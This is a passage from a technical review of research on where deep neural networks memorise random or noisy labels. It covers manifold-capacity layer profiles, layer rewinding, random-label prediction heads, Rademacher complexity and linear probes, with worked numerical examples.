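Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used this property to look for memorisation in VGG-16. They randomly permuted half of the CIFAR-100 labels and trained without weight decay, either for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) or until the network fitted more than 99% of the training set. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. At each layer, they measured 100 classes of 50 images in four groups:

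| Group | Images | Label in training | Label in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Training images with untouched labels | True | True |
| Permuted | Training images with permuted labels | Random | Random |
| Restored | The same images as in the permuted group | Random | True |
| Test | Held-out images | None | True |

The permuted group includes the one image in a hundred that received its own label back by chance, so the label carries no information about the picture. If these images were left out, a random label "apple" would mean that the picture does not show an apple, and a network could use that.

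At the best epoch, when test accuracy was highest, the unpermuted, restored and test classes had the same geometry in the early layers. In the deeper layers, their manifold capacity rose and their radius and dimension fell. This was true even of the restored classes, although the network had been trained on random labels for all of their images. At this stage, the network still gave many of these images their true labels. The capacity of the permuted classes stayed near 0.04 at every layer, so the network had not yet begun to group images by their random labels.

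By the last epoch, the network had memorised the random labels, but the early layers had hardly changed and still grouped mislabelled images with their true class. The manifold capacity of the permuted classes rose steeply from the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers onwards, and their radius and dimension fell. In the same layers, the restored classes were harder to separate than at the best epoch. The last layers had separated images of the same true class and regrouped them by random label.

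The permuted and restored groups contain the same images with the same activations in the same network, and differ only in how the images are grouped. Weight decay, the optimiser and the length of training therefore cannot explain the contrast between them. This is a considerable advantage over the ResNet-56 comparison by Janik and Witaszczyk, where the random-label networks also differed in being trained without weight decay.

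Stephenson and colleagues found a similar pattern in other networks, though the depth at which it begins varies:

- **ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:** the permuted classes stayed at the lower bound until the last two of the layers measured.
- **AlexNet on CIFAR-100:** they became more separable in the last three layers, but less so than in the other networks. AlexNet also took many more epochs to memorise the labels.
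- **ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet**, a reduced version of ImageNet: the rise came in the last two layers, although the network had memorised only part of the labels after 1,000 epochs.
- **A fully connected network with five hidden layers, on artificial data:** the rise began after the second layer.

The last case shows that memorisation can begin before the final layers. Its classes were overlapping spheres in 1,024 dimensions, and only one direction distinguished each class from its partner. The network also had no convolutions, so either the data or the network's design could explain the earlier start.

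Class dimension also tracks double descent, in which test accuracy falls and then rises again as networks get larger. Stephenson and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18 trained with 10% label noise. At the last epoch, the class dimension of the test images fell, rose and fell again as the network grew, while the radius and centre correlation changed steadily. Class dimension peaked where test accuracy dipped, as expected if a higher dimension makes classes harder to separate.

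### Rewinding a single layer

If memorisation takes place in the last layers, undoing their late training should undo the memorisation. Stephenson and colleagues tested this on the VGG-16 from epoch 1,000 by rewinding one convolutional layer, which means resetting its weights to their values at an earlier epoch. They left everything else unchanged, including the three fully connected layers at the end, and did not retrain the network. When they rewound only the last convolutional layer, test accuracy returned to more than 90% of the best early-stopped network's accuracy.

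In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a large part of the lost test accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding either of the last two layers also recovered accuracy, and the final layer tested gave its best result when reset to its random starting weights at epoch 0. The network can probably tolerate this because its shortcut connections bypass the reset layer. Rewinding an early layer did not help, and the network lost more accuracy the further back that layer was rewound.

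The experiment shows that memorised answers depend on the last convolutional layers and that the features needed for new images remain in the layers before them. It is weaker evidence about where the network stores the random labels. Suppose an early layer detects a detail found in only one training image, and a late layer maps that detail to the image's random label. Rewinding either layer breaks this link. Rewinding the late layer leaves the general features intact, but rewinding the early layer also disturbs those features, and test accuracy falls because every later layer relies on them. Only the late layer would then appear responsible for memorising the image, although both layers are equally necessary.

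A further result is consistent with this possibility. The early layers' weights were the last to settle, even though their class geometry settled first. Resetting a deep layer to its weights from a fairly early epoch left training accuracy near its final value, whereas an early layer needed weights from much later in training. The early layers' weights therefore kept changing in ways that mattered for fitting the training set, but their class geometry did not reflect these changes.

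### Why mislabelled images contribute little at first

Stephenson and colleagues explain the delay before memorisation by splitting the gradient, the quantity that determines each training step. Consider the weight from a unit in the last hidden layer to the output for class c. Let φ(x) be the unit's value for image x and φ̄ its average over all images. Let y(x) be 1 if the image has label c and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the probability that the network assigns to c. The gradient of the loss is

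−⟨y(x)(φ(x) − φ̄)⟩ + ⟨p(x)(φ(x) − φ̄)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over the training set. Only the first term depends on the labels. At the start of training, the network gives every class about the same probability, so p(x) is nearly constant. The deviations φ(x) − φ̄ average to zero, and the second term almost vanishes.

That leaves the first term, which adds up the deviations of all images with label c. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with half the labels permuted, about 250 of the images labelled "apple" are correctly labelled and 250 are random. Suppose the unit responds to red, its values have a standard deviation of 1, and apples are on average 0.5 above the mean. The correctly labelled apples then contribute 250 × 0.5 = 125. The deviations of the random images mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √250 ≈ 16, positive or negative. The correct labels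 have about eight times as much influence on the weight. With ten times as many images, the ratio would be about 25, because the first sum grows in proportion to the number of images and the second only with its square root.

A similar argument covers the other layers as long as the weights are small, and the measured gradients mostly agreed with it. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, correctly labelled images dominated the label-dependent part of the gradient until about epoch 150, after which images with permuted labels contributed about equally. In AlexNet, however, images with permuted labels contributed heavily in the last two layers early in training.

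The cancellation weakens once the network has fitted the correct labels, which explains when memorisation begins. But it applies to early and deep layers alike, so it does not explain where memorisation happens. Stephenson and colleagues found that the gradients in the early layers of VGG-16 became small only well after the network had memorised the labels. This rules out the explanation that early layers stop learning before memorisation begins because the gradient shrinks on its way back to them. The researchers leave open why layers with gradients of similar size behave so differently.

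### What stable class geometry can hide

In the early layers, the unpermuted training classes and the test classes were similarly separable, even after 1,000 epochs. Their separability should have differed if these layers had adapted to the training classes in a way that did not carry over to new images. The match is therefore good evidence, though not the only evidence, that the early layers generalise, treating the images of a class alike whether or not the network has trained on them.

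The early weights may still hold information about the memorised images, and a linear classifier may still be able to separate the permuted classes despite their manifold capacity of 0.04. The first convolutional layer of this VGG-16 outputs 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers, and in that many dimensions a hyperplane can split 25,000 unstructured points into almost any two groups. Manifold capacity measures how few random directions are enough to separate the classes, but a later layer can use directions chosen by training.

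Manifold capacity can barely change even when a readout could identify almost all the random labels, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the representations in this layer have length 1 and spread equally in all directions, so that the standard deviation along any one direction is 1/√65,536 = 0.0039. Suppose also that training shifts all images with the same random label by 0.02, in a separate direction for each label. That shift is five standard deviations, enough for a readout with one direction per label to identify more than 98% of the random labels. But a projection onto 2,500 random directions reduces the shift to one standard deviation. The hyperplane also has to work for all 100 classes at once, which leaves about a tenth of a standard deviation for each. Manifold capacity would rise by less than 1%, which is too little to notice.

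Nobody has shown that early layers contain such marks, but the measure could not rule them out. Information about single images would be even harder to detect, because each value summarises 5,000 images. The profiles therefore support a conclusion about classes, namely that the early layers do not substantially regroup images by random label.

### From half the labels to all of them

In a network with 50% label noise, correct labels can shape the early layers before memorisation begins. With fully random labels, no labels are correct, so the gradient argument no longer implies that one group of images has an advantage. Only chance correlations remain early in training. Chowers and Weiss showed that, in the first layer, these still produce filters that reflect the image patches. Their result does not establish whether later layers also keep the true classes together.

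Stephenson and colleagues varied the share of permuted labels from none to all in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and measured the first, middle and last layers. In the first and middle layers, the restored and test classes remained equally separable at every level of noise, and the permuted classes stayed near the lower bound. The manifold capacity of the true classes in the middle layer fell slightly at high noise. In the last layer, the test classes became much harder to separate as the noise increased. So the main contrast carries over to fully random labels, at least at these three depths. Collins and colleagues found with their compression test that memorisation begins earlier in the network when all labels are random, but three layers are too few to test this.

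Other evidence suggests that fully random labels differ from moderate label noise in kind as well as amount. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* compares two representations by taking each image's nearest neighbour in one and checking how near that neighbour is in the other. In very wide convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, moderate label noise barely changed the last hidden layer by this measure, and most of the damage appeared in the scores computed from that layer. In networks with a single hidden layer trained on MNIST, fully random labels made the hidden layer less informative than one with random weights, and a classifier trained on it with true labels did worse on test images. Because these networks have only one hidden layer, the result doesn't show how the damage would be distributed over depth.

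Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the true classes can still be read from a network's layers after training on noisy labels. For each class, their probe finds the subspace spanned by the principal components that account for 99% of the variance in a layer's output. It then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace is at the smallest angle to the image's representation. A convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) at a nominal noise level of 80%, which leaves about 72% of the labels wrong, classified about 25% of test images correctly. The probe classified about 75% correctly from one of the network's layers, using the same noisy labels.

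When all the training labels are random, the probe needs the true labels to define its classes. It then reached 69% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, 95% from the last hidden layer. In an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, it reached only 4%, against 1% for guessing. Training may contribute little to the high figures, since digits and clothes are already fairly easy to tell apart from their pixels. Still, they show that a network can memorise random labels without losing the information about the true classes, even in deep layers. So a fall in manifold capacity for the restored classes, like the one in the last layers of VGG-16, means that the true classes are harder to separate, not that the information is gone. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) transfers the information such a probe extracts to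 the network itself, which in many cases immediately improved its accuracy on true labels.

(Ketha and Ramaswamy describe the rewinding result the wrong way round, as if rewinding the early layers had restored generalisation. In the experiments of Stephenson and colleagues, it was the late layers.)

### Manifold capacity as a measure of feature learning

More recent studies have used manifold capacity mainly to study how much a network's features change during training. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou and colleagues varied how fast the hidden layers of a VGG-11 learned relative to its output layer. The extremes are lazy learning, where the features hardly change and most of the learning happens in the output layer, and rich learning, where the features change substantially to suit the task. The manifold capacity of the last hidden layer, measured on test images,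 was higher when learning was richer. They also proved that, after a single training step in a network with one hidden layer, manifold capacity rises with the size of the step and test accuracy rises with manifold capacity.

They also found that networks with equal manifold capacity can differ in geometry. Recurrent networks (which process inputs over time) reached about the same capacity from different starting weights, some with a large class radius and a small class dimension, others with the reverse. By the approximation above, a cloud with D = 20 and R = 0.8 has the same manifold capacity as one with D = 10 and R = 1.89. Two layers with the same capacity under true and random labels may therefore still represent the classes differently, so a layer profile should also include radius and dimension, both of which Stephenson and colleagues reported.

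Low class dimension makes the existing classes easier to separate, but it can make the features less useful for other tasks. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of design, optimiser and settings, then tested how well their features worked for classifying new categories. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on this test, and those with a lower class dimension tended to do worse. Low utility also predicted poor transfer. Utility, written Ψ, is a factor between 0 and 1 by which they multiply the approximation, giving α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D. The same tendency appeared in 20 network designs pretrained on ImageNet, each available in two versions. Where the older version had the higher class dimension and utility, it transferred better despite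 its lower ImageNet accuracy.

In the last layers of the VGG-16 trained on permuted labels, a fall in class dimension does not by itself distinguish learning from memorising, because either can compress the classes on which a network trains. It is more informative to group the same images by their random labels and by their true labels, then compare the two. The random classes contract in these layers, while the true classes spread out.

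Of these later studies, only *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), by Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, returns to label noise. It analyses the last hidden representation separately from the final linear layer. With noisy labels, test accuracy fell partway through training and later recovered. During the fall, separating the true classes took more dimensions, which means that manifold capacity dropped. Even so, a regularised linear probe on the same representation predicted clean labels more accurately than the network did, on both training and test images. Some of the lost accuracy was therefore due to the final layer, which made poor use of features that were still available. During the recovery, the representation matched the noisy labels better than the clean ones, so the noisy labels increasingly drove the updates to the final layer. None of this happened without label noise. Chou and colleagues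 measured only the last hidden layer, so the profiles by Stephenson and colleagues remain the main evidence from manifold capacity on how memorisation varies with depth.

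## Reading random labels from intermediate layers

Manifold capacity can miss information that a trained classifier would find. A more direct test is to assign each training image a random label and train a small classifier to predict it from a single layer's output. Two papers by Marlon Becker and colleagues do this in networks that are learning the true labels. Random-label accuracy is higher at earlier layers in the first paper but at deeper layers in the second. Much of this conflict comes from how much computation the classifier performs.

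### Rademacher complexity

Both papers start from a quantity in statistical learning theory. Toss a coin for each of m images x_1, …, x_m to get random labels σ_1, …, σ_m, each +1 or −1. Let H be the set of classifiers that a model can implement. The Rademacher complexity of H on these images is

R(H) = E_σ [ max_{h ∈ H} (1/m) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ].

The product σ_i h(x_i) is 1 if the classifier h gets image i right and −1 if it gets it wrong, so the average over the images is twice the accuracy minus 1. The maximum picks the best classifier for each set of coin tosses, and E_σ averages over all possible tosses.

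Suppose four images are represented by the points A (0, 0), B (1, 1), C (0, 1) and D (1, 0), and the classifiers are all straight lines in the plane, including those that don't pass through the origin, unlike in the previous section. Lines can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, and each of these scores 1. The other two put A and B in one class and C and D in the other. The best line then gets three images right and one wrong, for a score of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The Rademacher complexity is the average score, (14 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/16 = 0.94. It would be 1 if the classifiers could produce every labelling, and 0 for a single fixed classifier, which is right half the time on average.

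Labels set by coin toss have no connection to the images, so only a flexible class of classifiers can fit them well. Rademacher complexity therefore measures capacity as the amount of arbitrary information a model can fit, without counting its parameters or layers. Attri and Guth measured how this capacity grows with the size of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so twice as many images required about 1.3 times as many channels.

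The quantity also limits how badly a classifier can do on new images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018. But Zhang and colleagues pointed out that R(H) must be close to 1 for networks that fit random labels perfectly, so the bound allows any test error.

In that case, H contains everything a network design could learn. For a classifier attached to one layer of a trained network, H contains only what that classifier can compute from the layer's output. The result therefore depends on both the layer and the classifier.

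### How a random-label head works

Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, and Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same basic design. Each image gets one of n random labels before training and keeps it throughout. The network learns the true labels as usual, while a random-label head learns to predict the random labels from a chosen layer's output. The head's gradients change only its own weights, so the random labels don't affect the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had trained probes to predict true class labels in the same way, without affecting the network.

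Since the head and the network train together, low accuracy early on could mean that the head has not had time to learn. Becker and colleagues checked this on an ImageNet network by saving a copy after every epoch and freezing it. They trained a new head on each copy, always starting the head from the same weights and using the same random labels. The head failed to learn the labels on the untrained network and did poorly on copies from the first epochs, so the later rise in accuracy comes from changes in the network.

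The control rules out the possibility that the head could learn the labels from any features. It does not show that untrained features lose the differences between images, because those differences may be too small for a head to learn from in limited training time.

### Copied layers on VGG16

Becker and Risse measured a layer profile in a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100. Their heads are made of copies of the network's layers. At copy depth 1, a head has only the final fully connected layer. At copy depth 5, it has the last five layers and takes the output of the eleventh convolutional layer as input. At copy depth 16, it is a complete VGG16 that takes the pixels as input.

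There were two random labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each of the 100 true classes had its own head, so each head had to learn labels for only 500 images and couldn't use differences between classes to do it.

Random-label accuracy rose steeply between copy depths 5 and 7, whereas the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers lies between depths 3 and 4. Becker and Risse conclude that the network turns information about individual images into information about classes at these higher depths. On this reading, the last few convolutional layers belong to the classifier rather than the feature extractor.

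The location agrees fairly well with the manifold-capacity results. Copy depths 5 to 7 correspond to the tenth to twelfth convolutional layers. Stephenson and colleagues found that a VGG16 trained with half its labels permuted began to group images by random label at the twelfth layer. But the two experiments measure different things. Becker and Risse's network learned only true labels, and accuracy fell where images of the same class became hard to tell apart.

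A larger copy depth also gives the head more layers, which alone could explain the rise in accuracy. To test this, Becker and Risse widened the copied layers at copy depth 3 and found no significant improvement, which suggests that width was not limiting accuracy there. But they did not run this control at the depths where accuracy rises, and it added units to fully connected layers instead of adding convolutional layers.

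Moving the starting point also changes how many numbers the head receives. In a standard VGG16 for 32 × 32 images, the head receives 512 numbers per image at copy depth 3, 2,048 at depth 6, and 8,192 at depth 7. Even 512 numbers would let a linear classifier fit any labelling of 500 images if the images were well spread out. So the low accuracy near the output suggests that images of the same class lie very close together or spread over few directions, not that the layer is too narrow.

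### Single-layer heads on a transformer

The second profile comes from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. It cuts an image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and processes them in 12 blocks. Each block uses attention to combine information from all the patches, then applies two fully connected layers to each patch. Even the first block can therefore relate opposite corners of an image, whereas an early convolutional layer responds only to small regions.

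Becker and colleagues trained this network on the 1,281,167 images of ImageNet with 100,000 random labels. About 13 unrelated images shared each label, and guessing would be correct 0.001% of the time. A head with a single fully connected layer, placed after the last block, predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of training. Its accuracy began to rise just before epoch 20, when the network's training and test accuracy started to diverge.

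They then attached a separate head to each block, consisting of a normalisation step and one fully connected layer. Random-label accuracy was nearly zero after the first block and increased with depth. They conclude that even abstract features remain specific to individual images. (Transformers often gather the information for the final answer in one extra vector, block by block. If the heads use only this vector, part of the increase may reflect how much information has reached it.)

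The head stores the random labels, because the network never receives them. The increase therefore does not mean that deeper blocks store the labels. The network provides a representation in which the head can tell the images apart. ViT-B/32 represents an image with 768 numbers, so the head has 768 × 100,000 ≈ 77 million weights, whereas listing the labels takes about 21 million bits.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the spread of the representations. If every image's representation is scaled to length 1, and the weights for each random label are the sum of its 13 images' representations, then an image's score for its own label is about 1, from the dot product of its representation with itself. Its score for a wrong label is the sum of its dot products with 13 other images. If the representations point in random directions in D dimensions, this score has a standard deviation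 of √(13/D), and the largest of 100,000 such scores is about 4.4 standard deviations above zero.

For D = 768, the largest wrong score is about 0.57, so the right label nearly always scores highest. For D = 100, the largest wrong score is about 1.6, and a wrong label usually scores highest. A trained head can do better by giving more weight to the weaker directions, but random-label accuracy should still tend to rise with effective dimension.

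High accuracy may therefore show only that a layer spreads images out, including images the network never trained on. One could test this by assigning random labels to held-out images and training a head to predict them. If the head learned these labels equally well, its accuracy on the training images would not be evidence of memorisation.

### Results for WideResNet

The convolutional network in the second paper is WideResNet-16-4, a ResNet with extra channels, trained on CIFAR-100. Here the heads use only the last hidden layer, so the results do not show how accuracy varies across layers. In the first paper, with ten random labels and one head per class, single-layer heads on this network reached almost 100% accuracy. Their accuracy kept rising after the network had fitted nearly all its true labels.

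Becker and colleagues used 10,000 random labels and a single head for all classes. The head's accuracy was low in narrow versions of the network and reached 100% in wide ones. Across these widths, its accuracy correlated strongly with how well the same design fitted random labels when the whole network was trained on them. Dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay and label smoothing (training towards less certain targets) all reduced the head's accuracy.

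Low accuracy on random labels can also result from a head that is too small. WideResNet-16-4 has 256 features in its last hidden layer, so a single-layer head for ten random labels has 257 × 10 = 2,570 parameters. At 32 bits each, they hold about 82,000 bits, roughly half of the 166,000 needed to store random labels for 50,000 images. Such a head cannot learn all the labels, however well the layer separates the images. When Becker and colleagues added a sufficiently large hidden layer to the head, it predicted many more of the random labels, both in this network and in ViT-B/32.

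They also compared random-label accuracy with Feldman and Zhang's more direct measure of memorisation, which measures how much worse a network does on a training image when that image is left out of training. Each image's random-label accuracy, averaged over 50 networks, was quite stable, with a correlation of about 0.9 between repeated estimates, but its correlation with the Feldman–Zhang score was only 0.08.

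Becker and colleagues argue that the Feldman–Zhang score measures generalisation rather than memorisation, because it tests whether the rest of the training set is enough to classify an image. But that is close to what memorisation usually means. If a network would classify an image correctly without training on it, the network doesn't need to memorise that image, even if a head can tell it apart from all the others. Random-label accuracy therefore shows which images a head can identify, but it doesn't show which ones the network had to memorise.

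Experiments with label noise provide better evidence that random-label accuracy is connected to memorisation. In vision transformers trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing lowered both random-label accuracy and the network's training accuracy on the mislabelled images. A network can fit wrong labels only by memorising them, so random-label accuracy tracks memorisation, at least across these settings.

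### Information present and information linearly readable

No layer can add information about the image, because it computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. Random-label accuracy can still rise with depth if a layer rearranges the information into a form that a simple head can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to run away.

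The four images from the first example show how a layer can help one kind of head and not another. Suppose the first layer keeps x₁ and x₂ and adds a ReLU unit h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 for B and 0 for the rest. A linear head can then produce the two labellings it could not produce before, because x₁ + x₂ − 2h is 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D. If the second layer outputs only x₁ + x₂ and h, C and D both become (1, 0), and no head can give them different labels. The table shows the Rademacher complexity at each stage.

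| Numbers available to the head | Linear head | Head with its own hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0.94 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, h | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂, h | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A head with a hidden layer can compute h on its own, so the first layer doesn't help it, and its performance changes only when a layer discards information. For the linear head, the first layer improves performance and the second reduces it.

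Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this difference for any set V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average of −log₂ p that a predictor in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label Y after receiving X. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the same quantity without X. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

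When A and B share a class, the best a linear head can do with x₁ and x₂ is give each class a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit with or without x₁ and x₂, so the usable information is 0. After the first layer, the usable information is 1 bit. If V contains all possible predictors, it is 1 bit both before and after the layer. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption, where decrypting a message adds no information but lets a reader with limited computing power use what was already there.

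The earlier a copied head on VGG16 starts, the more layers it has. A head that starts one layer earlier can match the later one by giving its extra layer the same weights as in the main network, so with ideal training its accuracy is at least as high. The rise in accuracy towards the input therefore follows from the method, and the finding is where the rise is steep. The accuracies at the early layers are weak evidence of what training did to those layers, because a full copy of VGG16 could fit these labels even if the main network had learned nothing.

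The single-layer heads on ViT-B/32 have no such guarantee, and their accuracy can rise or fall with depth. Becker and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers and found that its random-label accuracy rose to a peak at layer 7 of 12 and then declined.

So the copied heads mainly test whether several trained layers can still use the differences between images, and the linear heads test whether a weighted sum is already enough to use them. An early layer can score high on the first test and low on the second.

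The type of head does not fully explain the difference in results. Both papers attach a single fully connected layer to the last hidden layer, but on CIFAR-100 this head predicted nearly all random labels from WideResNet and fewer from VGG16. The two networks evidently differ in how closely they pull images of the same class together. Attaching both kinds of head to every layer of one convolutional network would separate the effect of the head from the effect of the network's design.

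### Suppressing random-label accuracy at one layer

Becker and colleagues also used the head to change the network, by adding a penalty of −λ log(1 − p) to the network's loss, where p is the probability that the head gives to an image's random label and λ sets the penalty's strength. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward correct predictions.) The head continues to learn the random labels, while the penalty pushes the network towards representations from which the head can't predict them.

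When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only after the last block of ViT-B/32, random-label accuracy after that block dropped towards chance. It also fell after blocks 10 and 11, but it rose after blocks 2 to 6. They conclude that memorisation had moved to earlier layers instead of disappearing. They suggest that the network now converted details of individual images into class information sooner, so the head at the end could not detect those details. The true class became easier to predict from earlier blocks, which fits this explanation.

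The penalty could also have caused the increase more directly. The gradients it sends into the network depend on the random labels, and pushing each image away from its own label requires telling the images apart. Training heads on a second, independent set of random labels could show whether the early blocks had become better at separating images in general.

Becker and colleagues tested whether the penalty had only stopped one particular head from reading the labels. They froze a network trained with the penalty and trained a new head on its last layer, using the same random labels. The new head reached 14.65% accuracy, compared with about 70% without the penalty. Most of the drop therefore applies to any linear head, though the new head still scored far above chance.

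Applying a penalty at block 8 alone shows the limits of such a measurement most clearly. Random-label accuracy fell almost to zero after block 8, but it fell only slightly after the neighbouring blocks and recovered quickly in later ones. Block 9 receives input only from block 8, so the information needed to identify the images must have passed through block 8 in a form that its head could not use.

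Applying the penalty after every block lowered accuracy at all 12 block outputs, but heads placed inside the last four blocks, after the attention step and after the first fully connected layer, still predicted some of the random labels. Measurements taken only between blocks would not have shown this.

In WideResNet, the penalty at the last hidden layer brought random-label accuracy down to chance, yet the network still fitted more than 99.9% of its training images. Its test accuracy, already far lower, fell further. The network must still have relied on details of individual training images, even though the head found no trace of them at the end. A layer that maps all training images of a class to nearly the same point would produce this result, whatever the earlier layers did to get them there. (On ImageNet, by contrast, the penalty at the last block raised the transformer's test accuracy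 by 1.5 points, to 68.5%.)

### Whether one layer is the seat of memorisation

These results are a reason not to conclude that a network memorises random labels in one particular layer just because a head attached to that layer scores highest. The layer with the highest score changes with the penalty and probably with the type of head, and the block 8 experiment shows that the information can pass straight through a layer where the score is near zero. The shift to earlier layers has been found only in ViT-B/32. In RoBERTa, a penalty at the last layer lowered random-label accuracy at every layer, and there is no corresponding profile for a convolutional network.

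Reviews of the wider literature do not name a single location either. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) finds no consensus on which parts of a network are responsible, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) concludes that the answer varies with the task and the network design. (The latter credits Stephenson and colleagues with the view that memorisation is spread over many layers, although their experiments pointed to the last ones.)

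In measurements on the weights, the first layer can even differ from the others. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) studies a network trained on CIFAR-10 and images of Gaussian noise, which it has to memorise. The experiment keeps only the part of one layer's weights that lies along the k directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. When k was about 45 in the first layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to its maximum, but the network classified less than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as k increased.

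This network's memorised answers therefore depend on first-layer directions that it hardly needs for ordinary photographs. But noise images have far more fine detail than photographs, so the network may use the extra directions to represent this unusual input rather than to memorise labels. Training on real photographs with random labels would remove that difference.

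## The depth at which the class label is computed

Random-label heads test whether a layer still separates images of the same class from one another. To find the layer at which the class itself becomes available, researchers apply a simple classifier or a statistic to every layer and look for the depth at which it succeeds. The depths they report differ widely, partly because each method tests for a different property of the representation.

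Suppose a layer represents two ships by the points (0, 0) and (4, 0), and two frogs by (3, 1) and (7, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. But a rule that gives each image the class of its nearest neighbour gets all four wrong, because the nearest point belongs to the other class each time. A rule that chooses the class with the nearest mean gets two right. If the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by ten, all three methods classify every image correctly.

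| Classifier | Correct at the first layer | Correct at the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear boundary | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Nearest class mean | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The class is available at the first layer according to the linear test, but only at the second layer according to the other two tests, even though that layer did nothing but stretch one coordinate.

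### A label problem that gets simpler with depth

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2010), in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*, measured how complex a classifier has to be to get the labels right from a given layer. They begin with the similarity of every pair of images,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²).

Two images have a similarity of 0.61 at distance σ and 0.01 at distance 3σ, so a classifier built on these similarities relies mainly on nearby images. The leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix describe its broadest patterns, and later ones add finer detail. Montavon and colleagues keep the first d eigenvectors, fit a linear model to predict the labels from them, and record the error e(d). When fewer eigenvectors are enough for a low error at a layer, the remaining problem is simpler. In their illustration with 12 points in a plane, the error is 50% with one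 eigenvector, 25% with two or three, and zero with four.

They applied this to MNIST digits that the networks had not trained on, using 2,500 images to compute the eigenvectors and 7,500 to measure the error. The error with 16 eigenvectors fell from layer to layer in an MLP, an MLP pre-trained on unlabelled images, and a convolutional network. The plain MLP began to separate the digits in its first layers, while the other two left most of the separation to the last ones. Montavon and colleagues attribute this pattern in the convolutional network to its small shared filters and pooling, which restrict the early layers to generic features. In a second experiment, which supports this explanation, they trained the networks to recognise whether a digit had been rotated or flipped. The early layers of the convolutional network still made it easier to tell the digits apart, but those of the plain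 MLP made it harder.

The method produces a curve for each layer rather than a depth, and the curve depends on distances, so stretching one coordinate can change it. The networks also had only four layers, so it is hard to distinguish a label computed late in the network from one computed in the last layer.

Linear probes give one number per layer and suit much deeper networks. Alain and Bengio trained a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The probe's error on validation images was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The error rose only once, by one percentage point, and it never dropped suddenly enough to identify a single layer at which the class is computed.

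To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all positions in the image. A probe on the input therefore received only three numbers, the average red, green and blue, whereas a probe on the last block received 2,048. Some of the improvement with depth must come from the larger number of inputs. Averaging also discards the arrangement of edges and textures, which matters most in early layers. But the probe error fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so width cannot explain the whole trend. Training cannot explain all of it either, because in a small MNIST network with random weights, the probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU.

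The depth also depends on how finely one divides the classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes probes on a ResNet-152 for 300 ImageNet classes and for the coarser division into animals and objects. Accuracy on the coarser division stopped improving around layer 124, while accuracy on the 300 classes peaked only after layer 151.

### The same layers under random labels

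Linear probes are hard to use with random labels, because the labels of held-out images cannot be predicted and a large probe can fit the training labels by itself. Alain and Bengio warn that the measurements from such a probe would be meaningless.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, partly avoided the problem by probing for visual properties instead of labels. They trained MLPs with six hidden layers on MNIST, randomising from 0% to 100% of the labels, and used linear regression to predict properties such as a digit's area from each layer. Predictions of area from the first layer were equally accurate at every level of label noise, but increasing the noise made predictions from later layers worse, and this effect grew with depth. They conclude that early layers learn simple properties even in a memorising network, and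 that deeper layers learn the random mapping.

The first-layer result is less informative than it looks because a digit's area is roughly the sum of its pixel values, which is a linear function of the input. A probe could therefore read it from any first layer that preserves most of the image. The decline in deeper layers is better evidence that random labels change what those layers retain. It does not show when the random classes become separable, which Graziani and colleagues left to future work.

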